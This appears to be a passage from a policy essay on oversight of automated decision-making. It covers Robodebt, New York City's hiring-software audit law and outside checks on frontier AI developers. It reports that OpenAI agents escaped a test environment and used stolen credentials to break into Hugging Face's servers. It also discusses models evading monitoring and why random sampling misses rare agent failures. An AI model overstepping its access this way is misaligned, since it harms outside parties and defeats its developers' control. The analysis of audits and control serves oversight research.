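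Recipients began a class action on the day of the announcement. In May 2020, the government promised refunds after the Solicitor-General advised that it was bound to lose part of the case. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. The settlement total of about A$1.87 billion included repayments and cancelled debts, so it overlaps with the earlier sums. In October 2022, a new government cancelled the debts of another 197,000 people whose cases were still under review.

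By September 2019 the government had spent A$606 million on the scheme and recovered A$785 million. After refunding A$746 million, it was about A$567 million worse off, before compensation and legal costs.

The new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022 and received its report in July 2023. Evidence of misconduct by officials led to a second class action, known as *Knox*. In September 2026, parliament passed a law so that payments from the *Knox* settlement would not reduce people's benefits, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared four other people, including Morrison, and referred nobody for prosecution.

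### Why correction took so long

Several bodies could object, but none could easily stop the scheme. Lawyers could advise against it, the tribunal could cancel one debt at a time, and the Ombudsman could make recommendations. The Federal Court could rule on the method itself, but only if DHS failed to end the case first.

The tribunal's rulings should have had more influence than they did. The law required DSS to take relevant rulings into account, and the two departments had agreed that DHS would refer important ones to it. But recipients who won had no reason to appeal, so only the government could take those cases to the upper tier, where the result would have been public. The government expected to lose such appeals, and it controlled whether the rulings became more widely known. DHS could therefore keep losing individual cases with little consequence, much as a health insurer can when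 few patients appeal its refusals.

The Ombudsman depended on the departments for evidence and put too much weight on the scheme's written rules, which were orderly but described a method that didn't work. A better test would have been to recalculate a few hundred debts from payslips, which requires no knowledge of software or opinion on the law. The Ombudsman's misleading approval was probably worse for recipients than no inquiry, because ministers used it to answer critics for two years.

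DHS staff could see the errors too. One employee, Colleen Taylor, raised concerns internally in 2017 without result, though she later received a national honour for her efforts. Her case bears on Kulveit and colleagues' argument that institutions depend on officials who can refuse or resist. Automation leaves fewer officials who see the files, and managers can ignore those who remain. Even so, DHS had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries when the online system failed.

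Elections didn't stop the scheme either. Voters returned the government in May 2019 while averaging was still in use, although the change of government in 2022 led to the Royal Commission. The prospect of defeat in court finally ended averaging, and a class action on behalf of hundreds of thousands of people secured the refunds. Few recipients could have paid for such cases themselves. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded service, announced its court challenge in February 2019, and the Commission later asked the government to consider the value of such work when it funds legal aid.

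In the United States, Michigan's unemployment agency had made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system it introduced in 2013 to detect fraud. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and could spread a quarter's earnings evenly across its weeks. People who failed to answer an online questionnaire in time could receive a fraud finding that no official had checked, with a penalty of four times the sum in dispute. The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from 2013 to 2015 and concluded that more than 80 per cent of those made by the software alone were wrong, as were more than 40 per cent of those involving staff. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much they helped, but their involvement didn't prevent false accusations on a large scale. Compensation took years there too. Claimants sued in 2015, and the state agreed to a US$20 million settlement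 in 2022.

### What the Royal Commission recommended

The Royal Commission made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. In the first, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It also said that people affected by an automated decision should have a clear way to seek review, that departments should explain on their websites in plain language how the process works, and that independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. In the second, it asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical quality, fairness and ease of use.

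The audit body would have no stated power to stop anything, and Robodebt already had an official investigator who could ask questions and publish a report. An auditor with technical staff and a right to data would at least be harder to mislead. Green's proposal to require public approval before adoption would have applied earlier, requiring DHS to publish evidence such as its 2014 comparison before sending the first letter.

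Some of the Commission's less prominent recommendations deal more directly with what went wrong:

- The tribunal's successor should publish first-tier welfare rulings that involve significant points of law or policy, and the departments should bring such rulings to the attention of senior officials.
- Proposals to Cabinet should include any legal advice on whether they require a change in the law.
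- Within three months of receiving draft legal advice, officials should have it finalised or record why they won't.
- The heads of agencies should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations.

Publishing the rulings looks like the most valuable of these and costs very little. The second person to challenge an averaged debt could have cited the first person's victory, and journalists could have counted the government's defeats. But DHS would still have been free to keep averaging. A stricter rule could give an agency three months either to appeal a ruling against its method or to apply the ruling to every similar case. This would probably have settled the matter in 2017.

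### What Australia had changed by late 2026

The Australian Government accepted all of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. On automated decisions, however, it agreed mainly to consider changes, including drafting a legal framework and setting up an audit agency, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026), the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead the development of a framework for federal agencies. By then, three years after the Commission's report, Australia still had neither the framework nor the audit agency.

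Parliament has enacted a disclosure duty that covers only part of what the Commission wanted departments to tell the public. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must include key details about the use of automated decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). This duty would have done little for Robodebt's recipients, who generally knew that a computer was involved and needed somebody to check its result.

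Officials who draft new laws also have clearer instructions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) explains that a system needs express legislative authority to make administrative decisions under legislation. This gives parliament a chance to object before an agency automates a decision. However, Robodebt failed in court because of its evidence, and legislative authority to automate a decision doesn't improve the evidence behind it.

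Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would go much further. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would provide public information about where agencies use automated decisions, let people override high-risk ones, and create a fast right to review. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) adds that agencies would have to assess risks and generally couldn't automate discretionary judgements. OPAX lists the bill as still before parliament, and bills from independent members seldom pass without the government's support.

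The government has continued to automate. Since late 2025, software has set the level of home care funding for older Australians. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reports that for most of the following year, staff couldn't change a result they believed was wrong. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) pointed out that even the new review tribunal could only order another assessment by the same system. In that respect applicants had less protection than people with a Robodebt, whose debts the old tribunal could cancel. Chaney credits complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate with forcing a change, but objects that staff can override the software only when a result is "clearly incorrect". If the change works, the government will have fixed this problem much faster than it ended Robodebt, which suggests that the earlier scandal made politicians quicker to react.

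In another part of the welfare system, the government suspended some automated penalties for more than two years because of IT errors and failures to apply the law properly. It planned to restart them in late October 2026 after changes to the software and staff training. Advocates quoted in *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) objected that the government hadn't shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

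A government can suspend penalties or debt collection fairly easily, because nobody goes without a service while the software is off. But in home care, unless the government keeps enough trained staff to assess people, a court that found the software unlawful might have to choose between letting it run and leaving older people without care.

More capable software may also be harder to prove wrong. People who received Robodebt notices could compare its calculation with their payslips, if they still had them. An older person who asks for more hours of help can offer only their own account and perhaps a professional's opinion. The government could reply that its system predicts people's needs better, on average, than professionals do. Even if this is true, the system could still be badly wrong about the person appealing. A tribunal would need the power to decide the case for itself, and members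 who know enough about care to do so.

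## New York City's audits of hiring software

By 2026, New York City had spent three years enforcing a law that requires employers to commission audits of their hiring software. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the United States. Employers and vendors have published more than a hundred audits, but these don't show whether hiring in the city has become fairer.

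### What employers must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that scores, ranks or sorts people seeking a job or promotion, if the employer relies on the result heavily enough. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit on its website.

The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. A notice on the careers page is enough. It must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one, so a candidate who dislikes the software may have to apply elsewhere.

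The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software selects 40 of the men and 30 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 30% ÷ 40%, or 0.75. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

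Combining sex and race can reveal differences that the broader categories hide. In an example in the city's rules, the ratio is 0.979 for women as a whole but 0.789 for Native American women. The software selected seven of only 17 Native American applicants who were women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. Because results for small groups are so unstable, auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, so the public gets the least information about the smallest minorities.

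Some tools score each applicant and let the employer choose a cut-off. The auditor of such a tool compares the share of each group that scores above the median, although few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above the median. The published audit would show a perfect ratio of 1, even if the employer interviewed only the top 20 applicants and 15 of them were men, which would make the women's ratio 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33.

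Many applicants also don't state their race or sex. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 83 per cent lacked this information for some applicants. It also calculated how much the gaps could matter. Suppose another 20 people of unknown sex had applied in the first example above. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 30 ÷ 120, or 25 per cent, and their ratio would fall to about 0.63. If the software selected all 20, their rate would be 50 ÷ 120, or 42 per cent, slightly above the men's.

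Under the worst assumption for each group, 70 per cent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

An audit may also reveal little about the employer that posts it. Auditors can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often can't tell how much came from that employer. If there isn't enough real data, auditors can use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores. With enough made-up applicants, random scores give ratios close to 1 however biased the real software is.

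Even an accurate ratio doesn't measure whether the software picks people who can do the job. Software that chose applicants at random would usually score very well. A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination either, because the groups that applied may have differed in experience. The required ratios don't cover age or disability.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For the study *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in autumn 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour per employer. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The proportions were similar among the 267 employers that were hiring in New York at the time, with 14 audits and 12 notices.

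The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, or may have used it in a way the law doesn't cover. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Some may have ignored the law or withheld a bad result. These cases look the same from outside, which is what the researchers mean by "null compliance", so they could count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law.

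The city's definition of a covered tool causes much of this uncertainty. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. An employer that gives equal weight to a software score, a test and an interview needs no audit, because the score doesn't outweigh the other two. If it raises the score's weight to 34 per cent and lowers the others to 33, it needs one. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' enquiries, 23 said it didn't apply to them.

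Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, says New York City's law has a loophole because an employer can properly say it isn't covered as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision. The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR creates a similar loophole, which the SCHUFA judgment narrowed. New York could likewise look at how often managers follow the software, but this would require the employer's records.

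Employers may also have published mainly their good results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

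Gerchick and colleagues' larger sample somewhat weakens the suspicion. In 53 per cent of those audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, so some employers do publish unflattering figures. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a full audit can contain 23 ratios and a single low one is enough to count it in the 53 per cent. But neither sample includes the audits that employers did not publish.

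### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the city's first two years of enforcement. Timko and Schmidt describe the review's method and findings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI, a consulting firm that sells audits of hiring software and would gain from stricter enforcement.

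The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for complaints. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the calls about hiring software did not reach the responsible department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

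The department had checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. The department had rarely used its formal investigation procedures or asked the city's technology office for help. These 32 companies had at least tried to comply, and neither check covered employers that had published no audit.

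The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The first point is weak, since most of the test complaints had not reached the department. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking, and more thorough checks that could include demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

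Sources disagree about whether the department could do more under the present law. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. But Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempts it.

The department has since become more aggressive in general. *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department also has more money, more staff, and a new research and data analysis division. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, and WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The extra staff weaken the department's argument about resources,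 but an investigator still has to suspect a particular employer before asking how it weighs its software's scores.

### What employers and vendors object to

Employers say they often lack the data for a proper audit. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that many don't record applicants' race and gender. Some auditors also criticize the law. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data requirements, demographic categories and the impact ratio itself among its limitations. Their company, Eticas, sells software for these audits.

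Another objection is that publishing an audit can expose an employer to lawsuits. A ratio of 0.7 gives a rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination claim, and no federal rule protects an employer that published the figure because the city required it. Even a ratio above 0.8 does not guarantee a successful defence. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for not publishing at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. An employer would pay that much only if the city caught it and fined it every day, so a cautious lawyer could reasonably advise a client to risk the fine.

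The law puts the duties on employers because the city has no authority over software companies based elsewhere. But most employers rent their hiring software, and neither they nor the auditors they hire usually have access to the data used to train it.

Employers could fairly point out that nobody audits their managers' hiring decisions. In the European Commission's hiring experiment, professionals working without AI had preferences of their own. An employer that replaces its software with biased recruiters no longer needs an audit. A job seeker who sees a ratio of 0.75 for the software also can't tell whether the company's recruiters would do better or worse, so Wright and colleagues think employers should have to publish figures for their recruiters too.

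That exemption still has some merit for anyone worried about gradual disempowerment, because it makes handing decisions to software slightly more expensive than leaving a person in charge. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. But an employer can get the same exemption by having a manager who approves every recommendation without reading it.

### What gives an audit right force

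The weaknesses of Local Law 144 come from five design choices: who decides which tools need an audit, who picks and pays the auditor, what data the auditor gets, who may complain, and what happens after a bad result. Lawmakers face the same choices when they write rules for auditing frontier developers.

The law's most damaging flaw is probably that it lets employers decide whether it covers them, which makes every other duty easy to avoid. Wright and colleagues would cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the city before using a covered tool. A less burdensome change would be to require any employer that considers its tool exempt to file a short explanation. Inspectors could check a sample of these, and the city could punish false statements more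 easily than it can now punish employers for staying silent.

Under the current law, the employer or its vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial stake in the employer or vendor. But an employer can still pick a lenient firm, or replace a strict one the following year. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that announces whether tools have "passed", and they found no published case of it failing one. The city could instead charge employers a fee and assign the auditors itself.

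*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how they access the software, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. An auditor who receives only a spreadsheet of past results can do little more than calculate the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own tests through an online connection, without seeing the vendor's proprietary model. An auditor could then submit pairs of identical CVs under different names to check whether the software treats equally qualified people differently. The audit should also record the software's version, so that readers can tell whether the vendor has since replaced it.

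Anyone can complain to the city, but applicants seldom know whether software scored them or how much weight the employer gave the score. They can sue for discrimination under other laws, but Local Law 144 gives them no right to sue over a missing audit. State lawmakers have proposed bills that would let applicants sue both employers and the tools' vendors, according to Fisher Phillips. The right to sue could matter a great deal, judging by Robodebt, where a class action secured refunds that years of individual complaints had not.

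Under Local Law 144, a bad audit result has no direct consequences. In an example of a valid audit in the city's rules, an imaginary tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer that published this figure would have complied with the law and could keep using the tool unless another law prevented it. Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum ratio, though they admit it would be blunt. One applicant can push a small group above or below the minimum, and a vendor might reach it by adjusting scores without making the software any better at assessing people. It might work better to have the city investigate low ratios and let it suspend the tool if the employer can't justify the difference.

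AI could make some of the enforcement much cheaper. An AI agent could repeat the students' search for every large employer in the city each week, although it would find only what employers had posted. More capable hiring tools would be harder to fit under the law's definition, which depends on a "simplified output" such as a score, ranking or recommendation. A language model can instead write a page about each applicant, which a manager may follow as closely as any score. Lawyers could argue over whether that page is a simplified output, but an auditor could still count who got an interview.

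## Outside checks on AI developers

New York City's law concerns hiring software that employers mostly rent from vendors. AI companies make their own software and increasingly use it to do their research, so anyone checking them has to examine how they work as well as what they sell. Banks, insurers and welfare agencies also use their models, and even a loan officer who can overrule a model has no say in how the company trained it.

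### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its AI agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks its staff gave them, up from 23 per cent in March. The estimate covers tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents were much better at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at writing the code that runs models for users (25 per cent). Staff chose which tasks to hand over, so these figures don't measure the share of OpenAI's research that AI does.

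Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in October 2025 that AI was already writing 90 per cent of the code there. AI's share of the decisions may have been smaller, because a person may have specified what the code should do and checked the result. But paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, so there is little reason to assume that the checking is thorough.

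The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do and whether people could lose control of them. Over 11 weeks, its team studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

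The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. The low end would mean very little has changed, while the high end would mean Anthropic makes almost three years' progress at the old pace in one year. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, whereas research often involves deciding which problem to work on.

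METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI by itself, less than a year away. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, which is weak support for that extrapolation. But even the central estimate, a speedup of about two times, makes the company harder to check, because Anthropic would have made as much progress during METR's 11 weeks there as it used to make in 22.

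Automation also weakens employees' influence over AI companies, a check that required no legislation. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Executives have good reason to listen to such a letter while they need the people who signed it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take away this kind of influence, and AI companies may be among the first employers where it disappears.

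### Models that nobody sells

Product safety laws usually start to apply when a company puts a product on the market. The EU's AI Act, for example, largely exempts research, testing and development before that point. This works well for products like toasters, because a faulty prototype in a laboratory doesn't endanger customers. But before releasing an AI model, a company may use it to write software, run experiments and help train its successor, and could keep its best model for that work without ever selling it.

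A model under test can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task and were not acting on a customer's request.

OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack, and they published a report in late August. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) notes that they called their investigation "brief". OpenAI also faces a class action alleging that the breach violated a Californian law against computer fraud. A lawsuit may compensate people after an attack, but it doesn't let outsiders inspect future tests before they cause harm.

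### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first of three state laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. It covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

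The law requires a company's framework to cover risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. But the company carries out the assessments itself, and the public has no right to see the summaries. The company must also publish a more detailed report about each new model, but only when it makes the model available to others.

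SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue at length about whether the Hugging Face attack shows such a risk. A rule that companies must report any unauthorised access to another party's computers would be much easier to apply.

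New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's law, applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. New York rewrote the act to follow California's law closely, so the two treat published frameworks and internal use in much the same way. The main difference is that New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. New York is also setting up an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers and has already opened registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

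California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. OpenAI says its median researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, so the fine equals one day's use by about 420 such researchers. A company is more likely to fear the publicity, or how a court might treat a false statement in its framework.

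Neither law requires an independent audit. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law that does. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large frontier developers to have an audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could show whether a company follows its framework, which neither a published document nor a confidential summary can do. But how much an audit shows will depend on who picks the auditor and what the auditor may see, as with the audits of hiring software in New York City.

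The law's timing is a serious weakness. If Anthropic keeps working at twice its old pace, it will make as much progress between the signing of the Illinois law and the start of 2028 as it used to make in about three years. Each yearly audit will then examine a company that may have replaced its models several times since the previous audit.

### The White House accord

There is no comparable federal law. Instead, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls on their models' capabilities and behaviour, including some to stop the models from hacking into other systems. Each company also promised to have an independent external auditor test whether the controls work, and to set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports.

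As written, the accord calls for more than California or New York does, and sooner than Illinois does. It also covers a company's internal controls whether or not the model is on sale. But Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people might oversee the companies. A board committee can ask management hard questions, but its members are directors of the company they are supposed to check.

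Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start, and its text allows that the steps might later become law. Companies can also begin voluntary audits while Congress is still debating. Critics told the Associated Press that the accord was too vague and relied too much on self-policing (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies were already taking some of the promised measures or had previously promised them.

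In 2023, seven companies made similar voluntary commitments to President Biden, some of which called for outside oversight. O'Brien and Miller reported that the commitments didn't specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable. The 2026 accord at least assigns a board committee to read the reports, but it leaves both questions largely open.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating a confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes three features that drew criticism: outside evaluators wouldn't need a licence, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and federal law would override some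 state laws.

Few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and a demanding licence might exclude small nonprofits such as METR while large accounting firms qualified easily. Requiring the government to go to court also protects companies from an administration that wants to punish them for their politics. But without a licence or some other minimum standard, a developer could look for a lenient evaluator, as employers in New York City can.

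The requirement that danger be "imminent" is harder to defend. A court could recognize imminent danger in evidence that a model is about to help somebody build a weapon. It would have much more trouble doing so when a model takes over another tenth of a company's research, because no single step looks like a catastrophe. A government that had to wait for imminent danger could do nothing about a gradual loss of control until very late.

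Overriding state laws could also cancel Illinois's audits before the first one takes place, depending on the wording. Anthropic conceded that this part of the bill was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator relies on the developer's employees to explain what the records mean and to point out what is missing from them. Tomek Korbak did this at OpenAI as METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI dismissed Korbak around the start of October 2026, along with Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

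OpenAI says that the three employees it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR that each employee had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI denies that it fired them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but it has not published details of the alleged violations.

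The researchers give a different account. Korbak says he was told, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI objected to her access to an executive's email. She had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

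In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the company was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it. They also deny leaking information about a new model design to the press. They worry that OpenAI will use the dismissals to limit METR's access, and that their former colleagues still at OpenAI are now afraid to speak.

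METR declined to comment, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company may have to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, even if they work on safety. It may also use a breach of policy as a pretext for getting rid of someone. Either way, an employee who saw the METR contact dismissed for unspecified violations has an obvious reason to say less to the next evaluator. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations, and an internal OpenAI memo "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

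California's whistleblower protections would probably not have helped Korbak. SB 53 forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. METR is none of these, and an employee who answers an auditor's routine questions often has no particular danger to report.

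The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes the team as the third safety structure that the company has dismantled. After a reorganisation, the staff who might raise concerns can end up doing the same work elsewhere, but an outside evaluator then has to find out who they are.

### What OpenAI's assessors may see

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The company announced the first version, involving METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the company's control over them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot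 with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests of model behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind to date and can set its own priorities within that run.

Depending on the project, assessors can examine unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, which is far more than New York City's auditors get from a spreadsheet. But they can't read the company's internal messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation, which an employee with a complaint about the company is unlikely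 to want.

Apollo may publish its conclusions even if they are unfavourable, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

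Auditors' independence is also a problem. Mowshowitz regards Goodfire's role as close to contract work because its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's rules include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which make sense because an auditor's best customer may also be its most likely buyer or next employer.

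METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a company can withhold even from the readers of a friendly audit. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors speed up their work. The concern is reasonable, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would make the problem worse. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

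Despite the redactions, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disputed part of the company's assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic sets that threshold and decides whether a model has reached it. Only an outsider who had seen the private version of the report could have challenged that decision.

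### Why better models are harder to audit

An auditor can't read everything that thousands of agents do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's agents work through 100,000 sessions a day and that one session in 10,000 goes seriously wrong. An auditor who reads 1,000 sessions at random has less than a 10 per cent chance of finding a bad one. To have a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would need to read about 30,000 sessions. At ten minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours, more than Apollo's six people would work in four months of 40-hour weeks.

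Checking a random sample works well for insurance refusals, where errors may be common. It can miss the worst things an AI agent might do, because these are rare, and a single one may be enough to cause a disaster.

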